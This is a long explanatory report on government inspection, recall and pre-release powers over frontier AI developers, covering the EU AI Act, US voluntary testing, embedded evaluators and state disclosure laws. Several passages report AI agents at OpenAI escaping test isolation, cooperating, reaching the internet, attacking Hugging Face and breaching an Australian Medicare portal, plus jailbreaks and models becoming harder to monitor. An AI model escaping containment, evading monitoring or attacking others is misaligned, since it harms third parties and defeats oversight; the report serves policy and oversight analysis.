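# Mandatory inspection and recall powers for regulators of AI developers

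## What inspection, recall and preventive powers are

Inspection, recall and preventive powers give a government legal authority to examine a company without its consent, order it to withdraw a product that customers already have, or make it meet safety conditions before any harm occurs. Governments have long held such powers over cars, medicines and food. In the 2020s, lawmakers began writing or debating similar powers over companies that develop AI, such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

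The products at issue are mostly frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models among the most capable of their time. Laws usually identify them by how much computation or money was used to train them. The European Union, for example, presumes that a model belongs in its most closely supervised class if training took more than $10^{25}$ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps), as the law firm Freshfields explains in *EU AI Act unpacked #27* (2025).

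That threshold comes from the EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024 and contains some version of nearly every power in dispute. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models through a department called the AI Office. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to compel developers, whereas before it could only ask. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) ranks these powers among the most far-reaching any government has claimed over frontier AI.

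### The ladder of powers

The mildest power is the information request. A regulator writes to the company, lists the documents or answers it wants, and sets a deadline. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the Commission must also state the request's legal basis, its purpose and the fines for a false or incomplete reply. The company must supply what the Commission asked for. If it refuses or misleads the Commission, Article 101 allows a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

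In these articles, a "request" is a demand backed by a fine. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a package of amendments to the Act, also provides for a "simple request", which a company may ignore. A company that chooses to answer one must answer correctly, and it can be fined for a misleading answer.

Model access lets an examiner test a model directly instead of relying on what the developer measured and chose to write down. Under Article 92 the Commission may evaluate a model when the documents prove insufficient or when it wants to investigate a Union-wide risk, and it may appoint independent experts to do the work. Access can start with the API (application programming interface), which customers' software uses to send queries to a model. The Commission's procedural rules, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), extend it to source code, the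 machines that host the model and the model weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who holds the weights can run the model. Examiners may ask for access to everything the company's own employees can reach, and may have the company switch off any logging that would show it what they tried. A developer that refuses access faces the same fine as one that ignores a written request.

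The 2026 amendments allow the AI Office to carry out inspections in the everyday sense. Its officials can enter business premises, examine and copy records, question staff and seal rooms. The company must submit to the inspection. If it resists, national authorities must help the inspectors, with police where appropriate, and the AI Office can impose a penalty of up to 5% of the company's average daily turnover for each day of resistance. Where national law requires a warrant, a judge checks that the coercive measures are neither arbitrary nor excessive, but may not review whether the inspection is necessary.

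This power reaches only premises inside the Union, so it does not cover sites in California where a developer keeps its researchers and servers. It also applies only to certain AI systems, not to models as such. In the Act, a model is the trained component and a system is the thing built on it, such as a chatbot. The AI Office may carry out these inspections where the same company or group makes both the model and the system, with some exceptions, or where the system is part of a very large online platform or search engine.

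A corrective order requires a company to fix a product but lets it stay on sale. Under Article 93, the Commission may require a developer to comply with duties it has neglected. It may also require measures to reduce a Union-wide risk if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about it. These measures might include stronger defences against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's safeguards. A developer that doesn't make the required change faces a fine.

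A recall order goes further and removes the product itself. Article 93 allows the Commission to make a developer restrict the supply of a model, withdraw it or recall it, and a developer that disobeys faces the same fine. Some laws and bills add an emergency order, which takes effect immediately, before a full hearing. The Commission can also order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, if the matter is urgent and it makes an initial finding that the developer has broken the Act.

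Under prior approval, a company may not release a product until an authority has cleared it. The regulator tests the product or has someone else test it, and releasing it without clearance is an offence even if it turns out to be safe. If the regulator does nothing, the product never goes on sale, whereas under the other powers it stays on sale. The 2026 amendments contain a small example. The AI Office must arrange assessments for the high-risk AI systems under its supervision that need an outside assessment before they go on the market. It delegates this work to designated testing bodies at the company's expense. The requirements they will check do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest, and the scheme does not cover general-purpose models.

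A preventive mandate is a safety duty that applies before anyone has been harmed or has complained. Prior approval is the strictest kind, but most preventive mandates do not require an official's approval. The European Union's general law on consumer product safety, *Regulation (EU) 2023/988* (2023), requires every manufacturer to carry out a risk analysis before sale and to keep the file for ten years. Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has forbidden companies to market AI systems that foreseeably and reproducibly generate child sexual abuse material, or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, unless reasonable and adequate safeguards are in place.

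### Recall and withdrawal

In ordinary speech a recall is any removal of a product, but the EU's product safety regulation distinguishes withdrawal from recall. A "withdrawal" stops a product that is still in the supply chain from reaching the market, and a "recall" brings back a product that the consumer already has. If a toaster catches fire, the manufacturer withdraws the toasters in warehouses and shops and recalls those in customers' homes.

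The AI Act took over the terms "withdrawal" and "recall" because its drafters built it on Europe's product safety regime, as Kaminski and Selbst (2026) explain in *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act*. The definition of withdrawal in Article 3 is almost the same as the one for ordinary products such as toasters. The definition of recall is wider. It covers any measure meant to return an AI system to its provider from deployers (roughly, organisations and professionals who use it in their work), and also "taking out of service or disabling the use" of the system. The added phrases matter because a customer who returns software can keep a copy and continue to run it.

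What withdrawal and recall require depends on how the software reached the customer. Freshfields lists the routes by which, in the Commission's view, a model comes onto the market, including an API, a cloud service, a chatbot, a phone app, a public download site and a copy on the customer's own machines. Withdrawal means ending supply through a route, for example by no longer selling API access or by taking the files off the download site. Recall means ending use by customers who already have the software or access to it. With an API, the developer can do both by no longer answering queries, since the customer never held a copy. The developer could also turn away new customers and go on serving existing ones, which would be withdrawal without recall. Ending supply does not remove a copy already on a customer's machines, so recall then requires the customer to delete the software or stop running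 it.

The borrowed terms don't fit perfectly, because Article 3 defines "withdrawal" and "recall" for an "AI system", whereas Article 93 speaks of withdrawing or recalling "the model", which neither definition mentions. Lawmakers left both definitions unchanged when they amended Article 3 in July 2026, as the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu shows. A court seems unlikely to find that the power has no effect for that reason, but a developer's lawyers could raise the point. The definition of a recall also depends on what a measure aims to do, so an order can count as one even if most copies keep running.

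### Hosted and open-weight models

Whether a recall can succeed depends mostly on who holds the weights. A hosted model runs on servers that belong to its developer or a cloud company, so access can be shut off for all users from one place and restored later if the order turns out to be a mistake. VERIK's *The Recall That Was Issued* (2026) reports that two hosted Anthropic models became unavailable worldwide in June 2026, within seven hours of a letter from the US Commerce Secretary. adhix's *The First Recall* notes that the weights stayed on the company's servers.

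An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. Copies then run on machines that the developer doesn't control and may not know about. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) says that such models cannot be recalled once released. The NTIA, a US Commerce Department agency that studied open weights in 2024, made the same point. A platform such as Hugging Face, the best-known download site for models, can delete the files, but people who already have them can go on sharing them. Corrective orders are also much less effective for these models, because users can remove built-in safeguards by fine-tuning (a short round of further training), and releasing a repaired version doesn't change the old copies.

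Withdrawing an open-weight model may partly work even where recall fails. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* argues that most users depend on Hugging Face for the weights, or on Amazon, Google or Microsoft for the computers to run them, and that a US ban can reach all of these companies. On this view, a dangerous model would still circulate illicitly after a ban, but ordinary businesses would not use it. Operators outside US jurisdiction would remain hard to reach. The argument is plausible for a company that wants to stay within the law, but much weaker for a determined attacker, who needs only one copy.

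A model that a developer licenses to a known customer, who runs it on its own machines, falls between these cases. A regulator can at least identify the customer and write to it.

For open weights, the most important powers are those that apply before release. *Responsibility follows control*, an essay on the author's personal site, accepts that the strongest argument for restricting an open-weight release is that it cannot be reversed. But it supports blocking a release only in rare cases where product safeguards and rules on use could not prevent a serious danger in time.

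### Duties, promises and threats

A developer may let outside testers examine a model because a statute requires it, because it volunteered, or because it wants to keep a regulator from using a legal power. These cases differ in what happens if the developer stops. If it had a legal duty, stopping breaks the law and brings a penalty. A voluntary commitment is a safety promise or access agreement that the developer may change or end without breaking the law, though doing so may cause some embarrassment. Breaking a promise made under threat of a legal power is also lawful, but the regulator still has the power that the developer wanted to keep it from using.

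The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models is a good example of the mixture. Signing is voluntary. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed, and as of May 2026 Meta was the most prominent developer that had not. But Christoph points out that the Commission has announced it will place more trust in signatories, and that developers that don't sign can expect more information requests and will have to give more detailed answers.

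Before it orders anything under Article 93, the AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the developer of a model in the most closely supervised class offers to reduce a risk, the Commission can make the offer binding by decision and close the matter. The 2026 amendments include a similar procedure for AI systems, with fines and daily penalties for companies that break a binding commitment.

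### The question in dispute

People disagree about which of these powers, if any, governments should hold over AI developers, and whether they should rely on voluntary commitments instead. Those who favour compulsion argue that a developer knows far more about its model than any outsider does and profits from releasing it. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, warn that even the AI Act leaves companies so much discretion, and gives industry such a large role in setting standards, that the constraints on AI agents (systems that act with little human supervision) could end up diluted. Those who prefer voluntary measures worry that officials may fail to keep up with the technology, misjudge what they are looking at, or use a shutdown power against a company for political reasons. These worries are more serious for some powers than others, since cutting off all of a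 company's customers with an ill-informed recall does more harm than wasting its time with an ill-informed information request. Some people who do not oppose regulation also have doubts about competence. Gardhouse and colleagues think that governments currently struggle to supply the expertise and money needed to oversee agents, and Christoph describes the AI Office's unit for the riskiest models as small and the pool of qualified outside evaluators as even smaller.

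## Oversight by voluntary testing and disclosure laws

Congress has passed no law designed to let an agency inspect the models of American developers such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, or order a model withdrawn. Oversight relies instead on voluntary agreements with developers and on state laws that require them to publish and report information. Compulsory powers would replace or supplement these arrangements, so the case for such powers depends partly on how well the current arrangements work.

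### Government testing by agreement

In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute, a Commerce Department body, test their models before and after release. The first results came that November, from a test that the institute and its British counterpart ran jointly on an updated version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. According to FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation*, the model completed 90% of the non-expert cyber tasks and 36% of the apprentice-level ones. Jailbreaks also got the model to give answers that its safeguards should have blocked.

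The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025 and kept the agreements. Google, Microsoft and xAI had joined by May 2026, according to *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a study of how law provides for halting machines.

These agreements have no basis in statute. The White House briefly considered changing that in the spring of 2026, after Anthropic gave a restricted group access to Mythos, a model that had reportedly found thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, spoke of an order that would allow the public release of such models only after they had been "proven safe". But the order issued in June set up only a voluntary scheme for testing before release, according to *Toward a Federal Framework* by the Washington think tank CSIS.

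A government request can still influence a developer. Later in June, officials asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6, and the company did so under protest until July. Perez attributes the government's leverage to the voluntary agreements. But the Commerce Department had also just forced two Anthropic models offline, and OpenAI may have complied partly because it expected harsher action if it refused.

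### Evaluators inside the companies

CAISI tests models around the time of their release, but serious accidents can happen before then. In July 2026, during an internal test at OpenAI, about 1,200 AI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate and reached the open internet. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, the model download site. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later.

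On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay proposing coordinated checkpoints as models grow more capable and a way for outsiders to verify what companies do. Each frontier developer would give a team of outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like access". The team would check that the company kept to its own safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess models' alignment (roughly, whether they do what their developers intend) during and after training. Amodei compared the evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside some banks, and committed Anthropic to the plan whatever its competitors did. The heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI endorsed the essay the same day, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to host evaluators too.

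Anthropic was the first to act. On 15 October, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team of six from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. The team has company computers, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and Anthropic's employees may talk to them as they would to a colleague. The team cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or details of model architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* attributes the exclusion of architecture details to a fear of leaks, since evaluators may also work for other companies. For the same reason, the team may not share what it learns even with METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects.

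The right to publish was harder to settle. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* cites a Reuters report from earlier that week that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. Under the final terms, Anthropic can't veto METR's findings and can require redactions only in narrow, predefined categories. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) quotes the company as saying that METR may publicly call a redaction unjustified as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed. Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit that is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of an Anthropic risk report, needs the company's approval before it publishes anything.

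OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. The assessors' terms differ considerably from one another and from METR's terms at Anthropic.

| Evaluator | Task | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people assess risks, incidents and safety practices | No customer data, privileged material or architecture; narrow redactions, no veto |
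| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people spend four months on whether models try to subvert their controls and whether anyone could tell | OpenAI selects the employees they may speak to and can redact confidential evidence |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A team spends six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests | OpenAI approves the team, can request redactions and bars results on internal-only models |
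| METR at OpenAI | A search for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by reward) | Narrower than METR had proposed; a second assessment awaits agreement on its scope |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Analysis of models' internal workings during training | Written mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings published |

Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI may also withhold material for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but agreed not to conceal data merely because they look bad. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo calls its right to explain these limits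 publicly essential to the agreement.

*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the terms of Transluce's access in unusual detail. Transluce's staff will see a few models, including at least one that only OpenAI uses, along with their raw chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers). They can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it, and Transluce will report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce accepts no payment and can take a dispute to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the unredacted findings. Transluce cannot publish results about internal-only models. This is a serious restriction because the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on experimental versions. If Transluce found a similar problem in an unreleased model, it would report the problem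 to the committee but could not make it public.

Critics immediately objected that this was not what Altman had promised. "Nobody has access to internal Slack," the company's messaging tool, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR. She said only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to speak to employees at all. In the same story, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (Boise State Public Radio, 2026), OpenAI answered that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, argues in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that OpenAI has the final say on too much of what is investigated. Transluce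 itself writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

The most telling objection is that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, as thezvi points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Checking this was the first job on Amodei's list. The blogger still welcomes the pilots, since nobody forced OpenAI to run them and the assessors are credible. That seems fair, because a narrow study of raw training records can find things that no outsider could find from a public chatbot, even if it doesn't examine the company's general conduct.

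The companies can also let the arrangements lapse. OpenAI's agreements with Apollo and Transluce are short pilots. OpenAI and Transluce intend to carry out a longer assessment in early 2027 but haven't settled the details. Anthropic's arrangement with METR is more ambitious, but no law requires the company to continue it. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, written before the terms were public, SE Gyges (2026) argued that METR would have no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. Gyges also doubts METR's independence, citing METR's acknowledgement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Anthropic's rule that evaluators hold no equity in the company doesn't cover friendships. The comparison with banks is weakest here, because a bank examiner works for the state and the bank can't dismiss the examiner.

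### State disclosure laws

American states have gone further than Congress, though mostly by requiring paperwork. CSIS compared six state bills with the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice, a set of international company commitments, and a proposal by Anthropic. These documents repeatedly call for developers to adopt a safety framework, publish it (often with redactions), assess how dangerous their models are, and take steps to reduce the danger. The state bills address catastrophes, which they define by thresholds such as 50 or 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

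California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, is the best-known of these laws. Its strictest requirements apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than $10^{26}$ operations, ten times the threshold for the EU's closest supervision. These developers must publish and follow a safety framework, and release a report with each new frontier model. They must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The state's Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

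Those violations include a company's failure to follow its own published framework, so a court can enforce it under SB 53. However, the company still writes the framework and can change it without anyone's consent. It must publish any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days.

New York's RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's SB 53. The agreed version carries fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and takes effect in January 2027. An earlier version also required developers to hire outside evaluators, but legislators removed that provision after fierce opposition. California legislators added a similar requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it before the final version. Developers there need only disclose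 whether they used an outside evaluator.

Illinois kept the requirement for third-party audits of frontier developers in SB 315, which CSIS describes as recently approved in a comparison running to June 2026. This is the largest difference among the state laws, because an auditor can check a developer's account against its records, while a reader of a published framework has to trust it. The value of the audits will depend heavily on who chooses and pays the auditors.

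None of these laws allows an official to switch off a model. California came closest with SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" of their models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, and the newer bills left out this requirement. Perez finds that state AI statutes impose duties to report, assess or disclose but give no power to interrupt a running system. On that reading, Connecticut's pilot of independent verifiers (private bodies that assess a developer's safety practices) doesn't provide that power either. SB 53 gives officials no right to enter a laboratory or test a model. They start from what the company files and have to open an ordinary investigation if they suspect that a filing is false.

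The laws may not last in their present form. A December 2025 executive order created a federal task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and in March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override the ones it considers cumbersome.

### The record so far

Outside evaluators have found problems at OpenAI. OpenAI's first account of the Hugging Face attack described a single system that had strayed while pursuing the goal of its test. In late August, OpenAI's technical report and a separate investigation by researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, instead described hundreds of cooperating agents. The two organisations later reported several gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring of its agents, and OpenAI said it had fixed those affecting its production safeguards, although the evaluators had not verified the fixes, according to CNA's *External evaluators find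 flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

Evaluators have also publicly disagreed with a company. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. For that review, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a broader right than the one it announced for the embedded team. METR could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything, but could not make Anthropic act on the finding.

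These investigations have been small. The team that studied the Hugging Face attack had six days on site, over three visits. It had so much material to read that it delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement it considered much worse than a human researcher's. Mother Jones counts this against the study, but it is also a reason for longer access, which a company can grant voluntarily and a regulator could demand. Companies have at least cooperated fairly widely. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to their most capable internal models, and METR reported that, except where noted, redactions had removed nothing important to its conclusions.

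Promises about a company's own future conduct have fared worse. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define ASL-4, a tier of its safety scheme, before it reached the tier below, ASL-3. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that in May 2025 the company applied ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4 without having published the full ASL-4 definition. Anthropic replied that a 2024 revision had replaced the old policy and that the current one contained ASL-4 thresholds. Obsolete found those thresholds less specific than the original promise, which had also covered tests to give warning of the next tier.

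Anthropic made a larger retreat in February 2026, when it dropped its unilateral commitment to pause. The Next Web reported that the organisers of a November statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" cited the decision. A developer may have good reasons for such a change, since a company that stops alone can't make its competitors stop. But a commitment to pause matters most when pausing is expensive, which is also when a company has the most reason to revise it. SB 53 would allow the revision if the developer published it and gave reasons.

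Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) tried to measure compliance more systematically in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They turned eight commitments that companies had made to the Biden administration into a detailed scoring rubric and applied it to the public record of 16 companies. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. The average for securing model weights was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. The method counts only what companies disclose, so a zero means that outsiders had no evidence the company had kept its commitment, though it may still have secured its weights.

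Disclosure after an accident has been slow in at least one serious case. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but the government didn't learn of it until September. Information Age reported in November that the prime minister considered the direct effects minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* mentions the hacking of an Australian government website among the cases that came to light after the Hugging Face attack.

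American reporting laws probably wouldn't have closed this gap. SB 53 treats a loss of control over a model as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A breach with minor effects may well fall outside both definitions, and even if it didn't, the report would go to an office in California. The 15-day deadline runs from the developer's discovery of the incident, so it never starts if the company doesn't notice what its agents are doing.

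California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November, the day the company announced its four assessors. The suit relies on public nuisance and on a state law against unfair or fraudulent business practices, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) and other outlets. Bonta's office alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped from their testing environment, and that it has admitted losing control of them at least 80 times. OpenAI answers that it published a detailed technical report, commissioned an independent one and notified the organisations affected, and that the suit singles it out for a problem every major laboratory has found. No court has yet tested the allegations.

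Bonta had served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena in September. According to the complaint, quoted in The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, OpenAI responded with "just a smattering of publicly available information", some blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. If that is accurate, the company gave the state's lawyers less than it had agreed to show its chosen evaluators. It would also show that legal compulsion does not guarantee prompt disclosure, since the subpoena had produced little after nearly two months.

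## The European Commission's powers over general-purpose models

The European Commission first used its powers over general-purpose models in late August 2026, when it sent formal questions to the models' developers. The recipients included OpenAI and Anthropic, which had both disclosed that their agents broke out of test environments during the summer and attacked other organisations. By early December the Commission had sent the two companies further questions and was studying their replies. It can go on to test a model, order its withdrawal and fine the developer, subject to review by the EU's courts.

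Under Article 88 of the AI Act, only the Commission can enforce the rules on general-purpose models. National authorities can ask it to step in, but they can't take action against a developer over its model themselves. As the Commission explains in its guidance, the rules apply to anyone who places a model on the EU market, wherever they are based, so they cover OpenAI and DeepSeek as well as Mistral.

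### From dialogue to formal questions

Developers' duties began in August 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce them. The AI Office spent that year in "technical compliance dialogues" with developers about how they assess and reduce risks. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls these dialogues "a first tool of choice". The Office plans to continue them, if anything more intensively, and may use its formal powers when dialogue is not enough. Developers do not break the law by giving vague answers in a dialogue.

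The next step is an information request under Article 91. The European Commission can demand the documents that the Act requires developers to keep, and any other information it needs to judge whether they comply. That could include internal incident logs, as long as the Commission can connect them to a legal duty. The Act sets no standard deadline, so the Commission chooses one for each request and can extend it if the developer gives good reasons before the deadline passes.

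The AI Office sent its first requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (GPAI stands for general-purpose AI). Mätzler's firm represents developers in the EU, so he is well placed to know. A legal briefing on Mondaq gives the date as 29 August and describes two sets of questions. The first asked developers of advanced models how they secure them, use outside evaluators and monitor the models after release. The second, about training data and copyright, went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a summary of their training data nor taken part in the informal dialogues.

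Mätzler reports that the requests were titled "Simple request for information". This is confusing because the 2026 amendments let a company ignore a "simple request" about an AI system, but Article 91 does not let model developers ignore requests. A developer that ignored the letter might argue that its title was misleading, which could matter because the Commission can fine only intentional or negligent conduct. But Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said in November that all the companies she had asked about safety had replied.

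### The questions about escaped agents

Virkkunen disclosed in October that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests. Euronews reported that the AI Office had found the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). On 9 November, Virkkunen told Portuguese journalists that the August questions had been general and that the AI Office had sent both companies specific questions about the incidents on 6 November. Anonymous sources in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* date the questions about the incidents to October, so there may have been an earlier round.

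DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques* reports that the Commission asked how many incidents had occurred, which of them affected Europe, which models were involved and what the companies had changed afterwards. According to a news story summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, it also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

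The AI Act already requires developers of the most closely supervised models to report serious incidents, and Virkkunen said that OpenAI and Anthropic had done so. But the Commission still lacked an overall picture. She told journalists that it had learned of some incidents from the press, and the companies themselves were sometimes unaware of what their agents were doing, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Information requests let the Commission ask questions that a company's report left unanswered, but they can't produce facts that the company never recorded.

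In December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson would confirm only that it had sent information requests and was assessing the replies. Under its procedural rules, the Commission opens proceedings when it is considering a fine. Opening them would not mean that it had found a breach, and it can close them without imposing a fine.

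The companies' best defence may be that the Act doesn't cover what happened. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers disagree about this. The Act exempts some research, and the escapes happened during internal tests. OpenAI's agents also ran partly on unreleased experimental versions. Bloomberg's sources suggest the Commission's answer is that the incidents may show a failure to assess risks properly during internal research. Virkkunen has said that the rules cover a model's whole life cycle. That reading makes sense for a law meant to prevent catastrophes, since a model can do damage before anyone sells it. But it is harder to reconcile with the research exemption, and the EU's courts have not yet ruled on this.

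### Testing the model

If the written answers don't settle the matter, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself under Article 92, either to check compliance or to investigate a Union-wide risk. An evaluation of a Union-wide risk may follow a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the AI Office. The panel can issue an alert when it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk across the Union, and it can also ask the Commission to request information from a developer on its behalf. The panel has 60 members, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh chairs it. Public accounts of the inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic do not mention an alert. The AI Office can evaluate a model without one, but it must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states.

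An implementing regulation sets out the details. The Commission drafted it in March 2026 and adopted it on 20 July, and it took effect on 10 August, eight days after the enforcement powers. The Commission requests access by a formal decision that lists the tools and components it wants and sets a deadline. It can ask for the weights, the source code and access to the hosting machines, and it can ask to inspect and change the model's internal state while the model is running. This would let an examiner, for example, suppress a pattern of activity inside the model and see whether its behaviour changes. The decision can also set minimum speeds, so that a developer can't nominally comply by offering a connection too slow for serious testing.

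Examiners with the same access as the developer's own employees would have more than most of OpenAI's outside assessors received. But the access must suit the purpose of the evaluation, and the regulation concerns the model and the infrastructure that hosts it, so it is unclear whether they could use this access to study the test environments from which the agents escaped or the messages the agents exchanged. The Commission would probably have to demand those records under Article 91.

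The Commission can hire outside experts to do the testing. Under the regulation, the factors it considers when judging their independence include shared ownership, management, staff or resources, earlier work for the Commission, and contracts with any AI developer during at least the previous 12 months. The experts must declare their interests and remain independent throughout the appointment.

A recent contract does not automatically disqualify an expert, because the Commission only has to take it into account. The evaluators now working with OpenAI and Anthropic all have recent ties to a developer. Excluding everyone with such ties would rule out many of the people who know how to test a frontier model, but if the Commission ignored the ties, it could end up with evaluators who need the developers' goodwill for their next project. It could avoid part of the problem by appointing members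 of the scientific panel, which it can do without an open call.

A developer can object to an expert in writing, and the Commission may end the appointment if the objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert fails the Act's criteria. This strict standard makes it difficult for a developer to delay an evaluation by challenging the evaluator.

### Commitments and orders

If an evaluation finds a serious problem, the developer can offer binding commitments in a structured dialogue, or the Commission can turn to measures under Article 93. Christoph compares the commitments to EU competition law, where companies often end an investigation by promising to change their conduct without admitting a breach. If the developer breaks its commitments, the Commission can reopen the proceedings.

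Under Article 93, the Commission may "request" that a developer comply with certain duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Such a request is legally binding, although the word alone could suggest that the developer is free to refuse. Article 101 allows a fine for failing to comply with a measure requested under Article 93, and the Act's preamble, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* reproduces, describes the developers' obligations as "enforceable" through such requests.

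The Commission can't carry out a recall itself, because Article 93 gives it no way to switch off a server or block a model. A recall therefore works only if the developer complies, whether willingly or to avoid a fine.

The conditions also differ by measure. The Commission may request steps to reduce a risk only after an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". The clause on restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model requires only that the measure be "necessary and appropriate". Read literally, the text lets the Commission remove a model on less evidence than it needs to request steps to reduce a risk. A court would probably reject that reading, because EU law requires measures to be proportionate and removal harms the developer more. Either way, the Commission would be wise to evaluate a model before restricting or removing it.

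The clause on compliance also has a gap. It lets the Commission request compliance with Articles 53 and 54, which deal mainly with documents, copyright and the appointment of an EU representative. It leaves out Article 55, which requires developers of the most capable models to test them, reduce their risks, report incidents and keep them secure. The Commission can still fine a developer for breaching Article 55, but to get better safeguards it must either evaluate the model first or threaten to restrict it.

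### Urgent measures

The ordinary procedure is slow, and a dangerous model could do harm before it ends. In urgent cases, the implementing regulation therefore allows interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market. To impose them, the Commission must make an initial finding that the developer has broken the Act, and there must be a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. The Commission could not use these measures against a dangerous model that breaks no rule.

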